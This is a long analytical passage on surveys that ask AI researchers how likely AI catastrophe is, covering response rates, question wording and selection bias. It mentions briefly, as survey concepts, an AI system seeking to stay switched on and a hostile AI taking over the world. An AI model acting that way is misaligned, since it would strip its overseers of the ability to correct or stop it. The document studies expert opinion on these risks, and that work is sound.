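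The means are harder to reconcile. The long-run question had a mean of 9% and the general version 16.2%, although the software assigned the general version at random. An "extremely bad" outcome ought to include nearly everything in the direct question. Respondents to the long-run question also had to assume that very capable machines would exist, which should have raised their answers. Some may have put permanent disempowerment under the milder heading "on balance bad", and others may have given less to each outcome because they had to divide 100% among five. Whatever the cause, the wording moved the mean by about seven points, more than the five points by which the long-run mean would fall if the people who never replied averaged only 3%.

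The survey's timing questions show a larger effect. Respondents gave machines a 50% chance of being able to do every task by 2047, but a 50% chance of being able to do every occupation only by 2116, even though an occupation is more or less a set of tasks.

The wording also leaves unclear which outcomes respondents feared. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes headlines in January 2024 about a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity, but none of the four questions was about extinction alone. Grace lists this among the survey's real weaknesses. Some respondents wrote in other dangers, and she has the impression that AI researchers often worry about those more than extinction. The 5% is therefore an estimate of AI catastrophe as this report defines it, and literal extinction could account for only a small share of it.

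Another objection, based on the experiment mentioned earlier, is that people who write 5% may mean something far smaller. In that experiment, the form of the question changed college graduates' estimates by nearly six orders of magnitude. The people who gave the tiny estimates had first seen examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and had to answer in the form "1 in X". Grace replies in the AI Impacts FAQ that someone who believes in a one-in-a-million chance and wants to enter a whole number would write 0% or 1%, not 5%. She adds that many respondents gave 10% or more, and it would be odd if they all meant minuscule chances too.

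Her reply deals well with rounding but is less convincing about the format itself. The three direct versions differ by a few words and all ask for a probability in the same way, so agreement among them shows only that respondents answered nearly the same question consistently. Giving a random few hundred respondents a version with "1 in X" answers would have tested the objection properly.

### People who opened the survey

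Of the 18,459 people with working addresses, 15,189 never opened the survey, and another 492 opened it but answered nothing. Of the 2,778 who answered at least one question, 2,650 reached the end. Grace's strongest evidence against bias concerns the people who opened the survey, less than a fifth of those the team contacted.

Few answers were missing among people who started the survey. AI Impacts reports that an average of 96% of the people who saw an ordinary question answered it. The question skipped most often, about when AI will be able to replace AI researchers, was still answered by 90%. Some 97% of respondents answered the long-run question and 95% answered a direct one. Grace considers the worst case, in which everyone who quit or skipped was among the least worried. The true medians would then lie at about the 47.5th percentile of the long-run answers and the 45th percentile of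 the direct ones. Both are still 5%, so item nonresponse did not raise the medians in 2023.

Dropout could still have biased the 2022 results, since only 73% of respondents finished that survey. Of the 738 respondents, 559 answered the long-run question, and 48% of those gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. In 2023 the share was 38%. If everyone who left early in 2022 would have given less than 10%, that year's share would have been 36%, and there would be no apparent fall in concern. That assumption is extreme, and opinion may really have shifted during a year that included the release of ChatGPT. But the comparison between the two years is less reliable than the comparison between the 2023 questions, and only the median, which was 5% in both years, holds up well.

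Grace also draws a conclusion about people who never started the survey. She argues that if researchers who find the subject ridiculous tended to avoid surveys about it, more of them would have quit on reaching the extinction questions, since the invitation hadn't warned them. The argument has some merit, but by then respondents had already put in effort and stood to collect $50 for finishing. A skeptic who would have deleted an email that mentioned extinction in its first line may still enter 0% at that point.

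The 492 people who opened the survey but left without answering are a better test, because they had put no effort into it. They make up 15% of everyone who opened it. They could see at most three pages before the software required an answer, and only the third mentioned extinction, so many of them probably left before reaching it. Some of those who did reach it must have left because they were bored or interrupted.

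But if all 492 left because the survey seemed silly and would have answered below 5%, adding them to the long-run answers would cut the share giving at least 5% from 58% to 49%, and the median would fall just below 5%. The median would stay at 5% if as few as 35 of them would have answered 5% or more. Grace is right that this group alone is unlikely to have produced the result, but the margin is thinner than she suggests by calling the possible bias small.

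### What the invitation gave away

The remaining 15,189 people could make a large difference. The team's main safeguard was to tell them little in the invitation, which described the subject as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. The team announced the survey in advance and sent most invitations on October 15, 2023. Reminders followed on the 17th, 20th, 22nd and 23rd, and the survey closed on the 24th. The two pilot groups had received their invitations on October 11, before the team decided to offer everybody $50.

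People had only nine days to answer the survey, so someone on holiday or facing a paper deadline could easily have missed it. Nonresponse of that kind probably has little to do with opinions about extinction, which makes it less worrying than its size suggests.

The invitation was vague, but it could still give clues because it linked to earlier rounds of the survey and included the organizers' names and affiliations. Grace thinks the links revealed little. The abstract of the 2016 paper, for instance, covers only when AI will reach various milestones. Some researchers know who she is, and in 2024 four respondents mentioned her first name in their written comments. A handful of people in AI safety also wrote to check that colleagues who shared their interest had been invited, which is the kind of enthusiasm that critics suspect.

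Grace has some experimental evidence on whether affiliations affected response rates. In 2022 she sent small batches of invitations under different combinations of names and logos, including Oxford University, its Future of Humanity Institute, AI Impacts, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (an organization long known for warning about AI) and no affiliation. Every combination of logos got a response rate of 8% or 9% before later reminders, and the differences between affiliations looked like noise. She points out that this was not a careful experiment, because she was also changing other parts of the email to get more replies.

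A test of whether a logo biases a survey should compare the estimates of people who answered under different logos. Even a careful comparison of response rates would miss the bias if a logo attracted worried researchers and put off an equal number of skeptics, because the sample would change while the response rate stayed the same.

Two of Grace's other arguments concern the answers themselves. The median probability of an extremely bad outcome was already 5% in 2016, when, she says, AI Impacts was "extremely non-famous". In 2023, the groups that seem less likely to recognize the organizers, such as people who took their first degree in Asia or Europe, also had medians of at least 5%. These arguments make it hard to believe that the organizers' reputation drives the result, but they don't rule out that the topic itself does.

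The survey's funding has also attracted suspicion. Grace and colleagues received money from Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which also fund work on reducing risks from AI. Scientific American reports criticism of the attention given to AI risk by effective altruism, the philanthropic movement associated with such funders. Grace replies that funding for such surveys has been easy to find, so there is little reason to please anyone. She also says that much of the money goes to respondents. She thinks it would be strange to spend about $100,000 on reducing nonresponse bias and then reintroduce bias to please the funders.

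Her reply is persuasive about deliberate distortion, because the team registered its analysis plan in advance and outsiders can check its calculations against the public data. Funders are more likely to influence which surveys get done. A foundation worried about a different danger would have paid for different questions, and newspapers would have quoted the answers to those.

### Comparing respondents with nonrespondents

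Grace and colleagues had the names of everyone they contacted, so they could look up some of the people who never replied. They compared 369 respondents with 589 nonrespondents on traits such as gender, region, citations and whether they worked in industry, and report that most groups responded at similar rates. With samples of that size, if half of all researchers have a trait, its frequency would need to differ by six or seven percentage points between respondents and nonrespondents to stand out from chance.

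Women were an exception, according to AI Impacts. They took part at about 66% of the overall rate and expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad. This has almost no effect on the overall results, because only about one in ten of the researchers surveyed are women. At that response rate, they would make up about 7% of respondents instead of 10%. Even if men's average estimate were five percentage points higher than women's, correcting the imbalance would lower the overall mean by less than 0.2 percentage points.

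People who took their first degree in Asia responded at 84% of the overall rate. They expected machines to match humans sooner, and their median estimates of the chance of extinction or disempowerment were higher, so a survey that represented them fully would probably have shown slightly more concern. Critics suspect that the survey overstates concern, and they rarely mention this bias in the other direction.

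Neither result measures how strongly opinion affects who responds, but a gap in response rates as wide as the one between men and women would be enough to pull the median below 5%.

Researchers' opinions are harder to look up than their gender, but some have made theirs public. The journal article mentions two widely signed letters about AI safety from 2023, and the team could count how many respondents and nonrespondents signed them. If signers were twice as common among respondents, that would be direct evidence of selection by opinion, at least among researchers worried about AI. The same check would identify fewer skeptics, because they have fewer petitions to sign.

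### Respondents who had thought little about it

Several answers suggest that people who joined the survey to sound an alarm about AI did not dominate the sample. Grace and colleagues found that 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. Of the 671 people asked how far public concern about future AI risks comes from misunderstanding AI research, 55% said "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". When asked what speed of AI progress would make them most hopeful, 39% chose faster progress and 35% chose slower.

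The survey also asked how much thought people had given to the social impacts of machines smarter than humans. Only 10.3% chose "a great deal", which was defined on the form as having a particular interest in the subject. Grace uses this figure as a rough ceiling on the share of AI safety researchers in the sample. Even if everyone in that group gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, about 53% of the remaining respondents would have done the same, and the median without the group would still be 5%.

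In her strongest defense, she goes further and excludes everyone who had thought about the subject even moderately. The remaining respondents had chosen "a little", meaning that it had come up in conversation a few times, or "very little", illustrated on the form by "I can't remember thinking about this". Someone who has barely considered the dangers of AI is unlikely to spend a quarter of an hour on a survey because of them. These respondents' median estimate of the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment was 5%, the same as for all respondents.

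The headline figure stays the same when worried insiders are excluded, which is good evidence that enthusiasts don't drive it. Critics who see the survey as a poll of those insiders have to explain this result.

It gives much less information about people who never answered. If the software engineer who deleted her invitation had replied, she would probably have belonged to the group that had thought little about the subject, and she might have written 0.1%. Her absence biases that group in the same way as it biases the whole sample. Researchers within the group can still differ in whether they find the subject interesting or absurd, and that difference could affect both whether they respond and what estimate they give.

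Groups with the same median can also differ in their opinions, because so many people choose 5%. Respondents who had thought more about the subject gave somewhat higher probabilities of extremely bad outcomes. Perhaps thinking about the risk makes people more worried, in which case those who have thought little about it are underestimating it. Or perhaps worried people keep thinking about the risk, while those who quickly dismissed it say they have thought about it only "a little". Respondents answered only once, so the survey can't separate these explanations.

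The respondents least likely to have taken the survey because of their views on AI risk have also thought least about their answers. Someone who can't remember considering the question before and writes 5% may be expressing a real judgment, or may just be choosing a small, polite number that doesn't rule anything out. Relying on this subgroup therefore gives a more credible description of what ordinary researchers think, but weakens the figure as an estimate of the danger.

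### Researchers who refuse because of the questions

Some people decline to take the survey because of their views on AI risk. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the association that runs the AAAI conference, told Scientific American that he read the questions and decided not to take part. Many of the questions seemed to him to reflect the viewpoint of people who worry about existential risk.

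The wording of the long-run question gives his complaint some support, because respondents must suppose that machines will one day do everything better and more cheaply than people. A researcher who doubts this has to accept the premise or quit the survey. The direct questions have no such premise, so a doubter could answer 0%, but someone who rejects the whole line of inquiry may not want to answer at all.

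Grace replies that critics who see the survey as mostly about extinction misunderstand its content. Much of it concerns timing. Half of the respondents also saw questions about everyday dangers, such as misinformation and inequality, before any mention of extinction from AI. Of the eleven dangers listed, respondents were most concerned about false information, which 86% thought deserved substantial or extreme concern. This is a fair answer to the charge that the survey is one-sided, but it doesn't provide estimates from people who have already left the survey.

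Nobody knows how many researchers refuse for reasons like Dietterich's. In 2024 the team added a link for people to explain why they were declining. Tens of thousands received it and 12 used it. Two of the 12 said one of their reasons was to prevent harm from this kind of research. The harms they named were campaigns to slow AI down and attention going to long-term risks at the expense of "systemic problems".

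Grace says in the AI Impacts FAQ that something like 10% of nonrespondents might refuse because of their opinions. She doubts that the true share is so high, and thinks that even 10% would have a small effect. The 2023 figures mostly support her view of the effect. A tenth of the nonrespondents is about 1,570 people. If all of them would have answered below 5% on the long-run question, and the other nonrespondents would have answered as the respondents did, 53% of the researchers contacted would still have given at least 5%.

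The median would drop below 5% if such refusers made up about 16% of nonrespondents. Two out of 12 is 17%, but even a random sample that small would be compatible with a true share from about 2% to 48%.

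## Other surveys of AI researchers and why they disagree

In the summer of 2024, a team at University College London (UCL) asked several thousand AI researchers what one thing worried them most about AI. About 3% named existential risk, meaning catastrophic or irreversible harm from advanced AI. Karanam, a member of the team, answered the title question of *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* with "Our survey suggests not."

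Less than a year earlier, the AI Impacts survey had found a median probability of 5% for an outcome as bad as extinction. People can quote the 3% to play down the danger or the 5% to stress it, but the two figures come from different questions. The same is true of most surveys of AI researchers that seem to contradict each other.

### The UCL survey

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) built the sampling frame for *What are AI researchers worried about?* from arXiv, a website where researchers post papers, often before a journal has accepted them. They collected 43,325 papers posted between January 2020 and February 2024 in four categories: AI, machine learning, computer vision, and language. Those papers had 165,226 authors, and the team emailed 99,516 of them, chosen at random.

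This frame is much broader than the AI Impacts list of authors at six leading venues. It can include a chemist who used a machine-learning tool on one project, or a sociologist who studies AI's effects. Three quarters of the respondents said their job mostly involved AI, but 32 said it didn't involve AI at all. Neither list includes people who never publish.

People had a month to respond and got two reminders but no payment. Of those invited, 7,595 started the survey and 5,318 finished it. O'Donovan and colleagues analyzed only the 4,260 completed surveys from people who had clicked "yes" on a consent form. They give a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started. The completed surveys amount to 5.3% of the invitations and the analyzed ones to 4.3%. AI Impacts, which paid $50, got completed surveys from about 14% of the people it reached.

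About 87% of respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, and 9% thought the risks were greater. But Tech Brew (2025) reported that four in ten opposed developing AI as quickly as possible, while 29% were in favor.

The question about respondents' greatest worry was open-ended, and 3,718 people wrote an answer. The researchers read the answers and sorted them into 51 categories, allowing up to three per answer. The most common were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the impact on jobs (7.1%). About 126 people (3.4%) mentioned existential risk.

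That figure depends partly on how the team defined the categories. "Alignment and control", which covers whether AI systems will act in line with human values and stay under human control, was a separate category with 4.0% of answers. Advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified safety fears (1.6%) and disempowerment (1.0%) were also separate categories. One answer in the safety category was that AGI (artificial general intelligence) "is approaching but we are not ready". Counting all five categories as worry about AI catastrophe would give a figure between 4% and 12%, depending on how many answers fell into more than one.

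At the top of that range, catastrophe would be as common an answer as malicious use, but it would be unfair to merge these categories and leave the others split. O'Donovan and colleagues also combined four categories about how people use AI, which together made up nearly 25% of answers. On any reasonable count, catastrophe was the main worry of a small minority.

### A top worry is not a probability

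A question about people's greatest worry lets them name only one danger, and they may well choose a likely, visible problem over a much worse one that is unlikely or far off. A homeowner whose greatest worry is the damp in the back bedroom may still think there is a 1% chance of a serious fire, and insure against it.

Suppose 100 researchers each give extinction a 5% chance and regard a flood of misinformation as nearly certain. They might all write "misinformation" as their top worry. Their median probability of extinction would be 5%, even though none of them named extinction. Another 100 might each put the chance at 0.1% but dread extinction so much that they all name it. In principle, any share of researchers could name extinction as their top worry, whatever their median probability.

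The two surveys' results agree fairly well where they asked about similar things. Respondents to the AI Impacts survey were also more concerned about false information than about any other danger on its list, and most also thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. Their 5% median therefore doesn't mean that extinction was their main concern.

The UCL figure implies that few respondents thought AI would probably kill everyone, because people who believed that would presumably have mentioned it when asked for their greatest worry. The figure gives almost no information about how many would have put the probability at 2%, 5% or 10%.

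The form of the question also affects how people come up with an answer. People answer an open question with whatever comes to mind first, leaving out dangers they would take seriously if someone mentioned them, so it is likely to understate how many researchers see a real risk. When a question asks for the percentage chance of extinction, even people who have never considered the matter give a number, so the survey may record opinions they formed only when asked. Measuring the size of this effect would take a survey that put both questions to the same people, with the open one first.

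Nonresponse matters less for the UCL survey's headline figure than the low response rate suggests. If people whose top worry is existential risk were 1.5 times as likely to respond as everyone else, their true share would be 2.3% by the selection-ratio formula. If everyone else were 1.5 times as likely to respond as they were, it would be 5.0%. The share is small in both cases, whereas a ratio of that size is enough to push the AI Impacts median below 5%. For the true share to be 10%, these people would have to be less than a third as likely to respond as their colleagues.

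The worst-case bounds, about 0.1% to 96%, are again too wide to be useful. Splitting the respondents by whether they thought AGI was inevitable gives a somewhat better check, though the survey left AGI undefined. About half thought it was inevitable, and 5% of them named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who thought it wasn't. So even if the survey had missed nearly all the doubters, or nearly all the believers, correcting the balance between them would leave the share with that main worry at a few percent. Like all weighting, this assumes that the believers who answered resemble the believers who didn't.

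O'Donovan and colleagues acknowledge that some self-selection is likely. Critics of AI Impacts suspect that its name attracts respondents worried about extinction. By the same reasoning, the name of the UCL team's Centre for Responsible Innovation might attract respondents worried about bias, regulation and corporate power. There is no good evidence of how strong either effect was.

### The case against asking for probabilities

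The UCL team deliberately left out probability questions. O'Donovan and colleagues argue that asking such questions treats researchers as if they had privileged access to the future, when their expertise is in their own field. They also argue that a forecast hides the uncertainty and variety of opinion that are normal in science, and that asking about extinction imposes one idea of risk on people who may hold others.

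Research in the sociology of technology suggests that the people closest to a technology are less certain about it than people one step removed, who see the results but not the messy work behind them. If so, confident predictions about AI should make us suspicious, especially when they come from people with money or political influence at stake.

Thomas Dietterich, the former AAAI president who declined the AI Impacts survey, made a related complaint to Scientific American that almost any result from questions that assume human-level machines could be used to support alarm. He has a point, because even a 1% chance of extinction would be terrible news, and few people who are unsure will write exactly zero.

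The objection about imposing one idea of risk is fair when applied to headlines. The claim that probabilities hide variety is weaker, because answers to the AI Impacts questions ranged from zero to very high and anyone can look at the full spread. A count of top worries shows which dangers people put first, but not how likely they think each one is or how unsure they are.

The argument about closeness to the technology is plausible, but the UCL results barely test it. O'Donovan and colleagues compared people's worries by gender, sector and three attitudes, but not by how much their jobs involve AI. Their argument gives much more reason to distrust the 5% as a forecast than as a measure of opinion.

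### Conference authors in 2019

*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports an older survey that did ask for probabilities and got a lower estimate. In September 2019, the researchers contacted all 2,652 authors from the previous year's NeurIPS and ICML conferences and received 524 responses (20%). The survey used the same five long-run outcomes as AI Impacts, and the median probability for the worst outcome was 2%.

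The 20% response rate doesn't apply to this question. Only 373 people answered it, including some of the 84 who replied when the team recontacted the 352 respondents to the 2016 AI Impacts survey. Across both groups, about 12% of the people contacted answered the question, compared with about 15% for the same question in 2023. The lower estimate therefore came with a lower response rate, which is the opposite of what we would expect if skeptics are less likely to answer.

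Respondents could skip questions. A technical error also left some questions out of part of the survey, so the team sent a corrected version in March 2020. Of the 608 people who responded, 235 have no recorded answer. The median for all 608 would fall at about the 18th percentile of the recorded answers if those 235 would all have given very low estimates, and at about the 82nd if they would all have given very high ones. Missing answers among people who had started were a far bigger problem in this survey than in the 2023 one.

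Zhang and colleagues found that respondents were more likely than nonrespondents to work in universities and had lower h-indexes, which measure how much researchers publish and how often others cite their work. They saw no evidence of worrying bias. But like AI Impacts, they compared careers and demographics, not opinions.

All 352 people in the recontacted group had taken part in 2016, and 268 of them didn't reply in 2019. If their 2016 answers can still be matched to their names, researchers could check whether the people who dropped out had been less worried than those who replied again. That would directly measure whether people's opinions affected who replied, although only among people who had been willing to answer a survey once.

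### Language researchers in 2022

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI concerned with human language, in May and June 2022, some months before the release of ChatGPT. The target population was the 6,323 people who had published at least two papers at Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) venues in the previous three years.

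The researchers advertised the survey on the association's mailing list, on Twitter and in Slack channels, handed out flyers and stickers at a conference, and wrote personally to some senior authors. They didn't send an invitation to everyone in the target population. They gave $10 to charity for each respondent. Of the 480 people who completed the survey, 327 belonged to the target population of 6,323, or about 5% of it. This isn't a response rate in the usual sense, because nobody knows how many of the 6,323 heard about the survey.

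The advertising affected who took part. About 37% of respondents found the survey through Twitter. People in the United States made up 58% of respondents but 35% of the association's members, while people in China made up 3% of respondents and 9% of members.

Respondents judged whether it is "plausible" that decisions made by AI systems could cause a catastrophe this century "at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war". Of those who took a side, 36% agreed or weakly agreed. This is close to the 38% in the AI Impacts survey who gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, but the resemblance means little. One person may call a 0.5% chance plausible, while another may reserve the word for chances of at least 20%. The outcomes also differ, since a nuclear war could kill hundreds of millions of people without ending humanity or permanently disempowering it.

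Many respondents disliked the wording. Some said they would have agreed if the comparison had been milder than nuclear war, and others objected to the idea that AI systems make decisions, since people choose the training data and where to use the system. Michael and colleagues conclude that 36% understates how many researchers are seriously concerned about AI's negative effects. That may be true, but such concern is a much broader category than fear of a catastrophe.

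Women were more likely to agree with the statement, at 46%. In the AI Impacts survey, women expected less extreme outcomes than men, both good and bad. So a survey that reached too few women could understate concern on one question and overstate it on another, which is a good reason not to apply one survey's nonresponse correction to another.

Michael and colleagues also asked respondents to guess how others in the field would answer. On average, they expected 47% to agree that scaling up existing techniques would solve practically any important problem in the field, but only 17% of respondents agreed. Either these researchers badly misjudged their colleagues, which casts doubt on personal impressions of what nonrespondents think, or the people who answered were unlike the colleagues they had in mind, which casts doubt on the survey.

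### What could explain the differences

| Population | Year | Invited | Responded | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS and ICML authors | 2019–20 | 2,652 | 524 (20%) | Chance that the long-run effect of human-level AI is extremely bad | Median 2% |
| Authors of two or more recent ACL papers | 2022 | Open call to 6,323 eligible people | 327 (5% of those eligible) | Is an AI-caused catastrophe as bad as nuclear war plausible this century? | 36% agreed |
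| Authors at six leading AI venues | 2023 | 18,459 | 2,778 (15%) | Chance that the long-run effect of human-level AI is extremely bad | Median 5% |
| Authors of AI papers on arXiv | 2024 | 99,516 | 4,260 analyzed (4%) | What one thing most worries you about AI? | 3% named existential risk |

The surveys of language researchers and arXiv authors had similarly low participation, but their results were 36% and 3%, respectively. Their sampling frames and dates differ, but the questions are so different that they could produce this gap even if the same people had answered both at the same time.

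The 2019 and 2023 surveys are the most comparable, because both used the five-outcome question. The median answer in 2019 was 2%, so at least half of the respondents gave 2% or less. In 2023, about 42% gave less than 5%. The share giving less than 5% was therefore at least 8 percentage points higher in 2019, a larger difference than chance would usually produce in samples of this size.

The choice of conferences probably explains little of the disagreement, since NeurIPS and ICML authors in the 2023 survey held much the same views as other respondents. A change of opinion over time is possible, but the AI Impacts median was 5% in both 2016 and 2022, so concern would have had to fall and then recover. Zhang and colleagues found no significant change between 2016 and 2019 in how good or bad researchers expected the overall outcome to be.

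The surveys also defined human-level AI differently. Most respondents in 2019 considered machines that could do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the typical paid worker. In 2023 the machines had to do every task better and more cheaply, which sounds more dangerous. The recontacted group in 2019 also saw this stricter definition, but their overall outlook did not differ significantly from that of the other respondents. The group was small enough that a modest effect could have gone undetected.

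Selection could also explain the gap. If opinion never changed and the 2019 respondents were representative, then people who give at least 5% must have been at least 1.4 times as likely to respond in 2023 as people who give less. That ratio is within the range Christiano considered reasonable. It is equally possible that the 2023 respondents were representative and that worried researchers were underrepresented in 2019.

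Even if two surveys matched in sampling frame, wording and date, comparing them would not show how biased either one is. The gap between their results would equal the bias in one minus the bias in the other. If the share of respondents giving high estimates were 8 points higher in the first survey, the biases could be 8 points and zero, zero and minus 8, or 20 and 12. If both surveys missed skeptics to the same extent, their results would agree despite being biased.

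## Safety researchers and people who volunteer an estimate

Polls of safety researchers, who work mainly on reducing severe risks from AI, produce much higher estimates than surveys of conference authors. Safety researchers chose their jobs partly because of their views on that risk, whereas the lists used to survey conference authors were compiled without regard to it.

The median of 25% given earlier comes from a poll at the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting that the Centre for Effective Altruism runs for leaders in the field. In February 2026 the organizers asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, and 59 people agreed to let the organizers publish their answers. The mean was 34%, and the middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%. The full range was from 95% down to 5%, which was also the median in AI Impacts' surveys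 of conference authors.

That 25% includes outcomes other than extinction, and even some harm that doesn't come from AI. One respondent put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment. Another thought the main danger came from the side effects of technological progress, such as a nuclear war after civilization collapses.

### Who got into the poll

To appear in the published results, people had to enter the field, get an invitation, fill in the form and agree to publication. The organizers acknowledge that the last step adds further bias. Their write-up doesn't give the number of attendees or the number who answered but didn't agree to publication, so the poll's response rate is unknown.

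The last two steps probably matter least. About 15 of the 59 published answers were below 14% and about 44 were above it. The median of all attendees could be as low as 14% only if the results left out about 30 people, all with estimates below 14%. Even that would be nearly three times the median of conference authors.

When the organizers posted the results on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter called Jan objected that they had mostly invited people from one circle, centered on effective altruism and two shared offices in Berkeley and Oxford. Jan guessed that this circle accounts for about 30% of thinking on existential risk and AI safety. Some attendees had read memos by prominent members of the circle before answering. An organizer agreed that an event about existential risk selects for certain views, but doubted that the memos had much influence, since many people had probably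 answered before reading them.

Another commenter named five schools of thought outside that circle: the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the protest movement Pause AI, academic machine learning, researchers who study how many AI systems and institutions interact, and a cluster around Anthropic. An attendee thought about half of these were decently represented.

Inviting more supporters of MIRI and Pause AI would probably have raised the median, while inviting more academics might have lowered it. People who think advanced AI is far off and work on AI's present-day harms would have lowered it further, but they have little reason to attend a summit on existential security, so the argument was mostly about which worried people to count.

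### Two surveys of the field in 2020 and 2021

In May 2021 Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk at organizations such as MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and 44 of them (38%) replied. The first question asked how likely it was that humanity doing too little technical safety research would make the future drastically less valuable than it could have been. The median answer was 20% and the mean about 30%. The second asked how likely the same outcome was as a result of AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended. The median was 30% and the mean about 40%. One respondent answered about 2% to both questions, and another answered 98% and 96%.

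Answers varied by workplace. On the second question, the median was 70% among respondents from MIRI and 26% among those from OpenAI. The median was still 26% without MIRI's staff and the people who named no employer, so MIRI's staff didn't determine the overall result.

Bensinger predicted in 2017 that at least 80% of safety researchers at five of these organizations would give more than a 10% chance to a claim much like the one in the first question. In the survey, 11 of the 19 relevant respondents (58%) did. Opinion may have shifted in four years, or Bensinger may have overestimated how worried his colleagues were, even though he worked in this small field.

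Clarke, ac and jonasschuett (2021), in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, describe an August 2020 survey of much the same field. They wrote to 135 researchers, and 75 (56%) replied. The median probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI was 10%, a third of the median for Bensinger's second question. Their definition also covered deliberate misuse of AI, which should have raised the median.

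Respondents to both surveys had all entered the field, but the choice of organizations and the answer format may have contributed to the threefold gap between the medians. Only one of the 43 people who named an employer in the 2020 survey worked at MIRI, compared with 5 of 27 in Bensinger's. The 2020 survey also went to more groups for which advanced AI wasn't the main concern. Its respondents picked from a menu with fourteen options below 10% and only two above 90%, which may have made small numbers look normal, while Bensinger simply asked for a probability.

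### How entry alone can produce a high median

A simple model shows how much of the safety researchers' concern could come from who enters the field. Imagine 100,000 equally well informed people who could all do safety research and whose opinions never change. Their estimates of the chance of catastrophe roughly match those in the 2023 AI Impacts survey, with a median of 5%, a mean of about 9%, and 38% of people giving at least 10%. Suppose a person's chance of entering the field is proportional to their estimate, so someone who says 10% is ten times as likely to enter as someone who says 1%.

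| Estimate of catastrophe | People | Chance of entering | Safety researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 42,000 | 0.1% | 42 |
| 5% | 20,000 | 0.5% | 100 |
| 10% | 20,000 | 1% | 200 |
| 20% | 12,000 | 2% | 240 |
| 50% | 6,000 | 5% | 300 |

The field ends up with 882 people, whose median estimate is 20% and mean is 25%. People from the most worried 6% of the population make up a third of the field. Even if all 882 answered a survey, their median would be four times the population's, although nobody in the field knows anything that outsiders don't.

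Under this rule, the field's mean can also be calculated directly:

field's mean = population's mean + (population's variance / population's mean)

In the model the variance is about 146 (in squared percentage points), so the field's mean is 8.8 + 146/8.8, or about 25%. If everybody agreed, the variance would be zero and selection by opinion couldn't change the average. People disagree widely about AI catastrophe, so selection can change the average a lot.

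The rule makes someone who says 50% fifty times as likely to enter the field as someone who says 1%, which may be too strong. If the chance of entering rises only with the square root of a person's estimate, the first person is about seven times as likely to enter, and the field's median is 10%. Choosing guests from that field with the same bias toward worried members would bring the median among the guests back up to 20%. The summit's 25% is therefore not surprising, even if its guests know no more about the risk than anyone else.

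Nobody has measured how strongly concern about AI affects whether people become safety researchers. The software engineer at the bank, who puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a thousand, has little reason to give up her job to work on the problem, but someone who puts it at 1% might well do so, given what is at stake. People also become safety researchers because they like the technical problems or need a job, which weakens the link between concern and joining the field.

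Selection also changes the outsiders' estimates, because worried people who become safety researchers leave that group. When the 882 leave the model's population, its median stays at 5% and its mean falls only from 8.8% to 8.7%. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* applies the same reasoning to forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive. People who expect fast progress seem more likely to go into AI, and especially into research on human-level AI. In a collection of past predictions, researchers on human-level AI expected it about two decades sooner than other AI researchers did. Most of the bias should be in the smaller group, the human-level AI researchers, but AI Impacts concedes that they may have known more.

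### How learning could produce the same median

Now suppose the 882 people enter the field by lottery, so their median on the first day is 5%, like everyone else's. They spend years studying the arguments and testing AI systems, and find the case for worry stronger than they had expected. To move from 5% (odds of 1 to 19) to 20% (odds of 1 to 4), they need evidence that is 4.75 times as likely to turn up if a catastrophe is coming as if one isn't. That is a modest amount to gain from years of full-time work. A poll would again find a median of 20%, but in this case the result would give outsiders a good reason to worry more.

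In most fields, people readily accept that experts worry more because they know more. If volcanologists are more worried about a mountain than the hotel owners on its slopes, few people would explain the difference by saying that nervous people choose volcanology. Selection and learning can also happen together, as when someone becomes a safety researcher after seeing a real danger. The entry model rules this out by assuming that worried outsiders are no better informed than other outsiders. If they are better informed, selection brings people who understand the problem into the field.

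Unlike volcanologists, who can check their ideas against past eruptions, safety researchers have no past AI catastrophes to study. The people who know the arguments best also disagree enormously, with answers at the summit ranging from 5% to 95%. If the arguments were decisive, their estimates should be closer together. The disagreement doesn't show that the arguments are worthless, since people who start with very different estimates can all revise them in the right direction and still disagree.

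The 2020 survey by Clarke and colleagues provides a little evidence on how opinions change after people enter the field. In it, 69% of respondents said they had lowered their estimate since their first year for one well-known scenario, in which a single hostile AI system quickly becomes able to take over the world. Respondents may have moved the probability to other scenarios instead of becoming less worried overall. They were also recalling their earlier opinions, and the survey missed anyone who had become unconcerned enough to leave the field.

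### Familiarity and concern

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tested whether concern about AI risk correlates with knowledge of safety research. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly people who had published at the NeurIPS conference, and 111 (about 10%) responded. Respondents rated how well they knew four safety research ideas and how far they agreed with nine statements about AI. One of the ideas was instrumental convergence, the tendency of AI systems with very different goals to pursue the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on. About 63% of respondents had never heard of it or had only heard the name.

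People who knew AI safety ideas were generally less dismissive of the risk. Among those familiar with scalable oversight (ways of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some skepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it.

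The correlations were weak, however. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, so it accounted for about 5% of the variation in answers. It correlated at only 0.09 with the belief that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Most respondents agreed with that statement whether or not they knew the terms.

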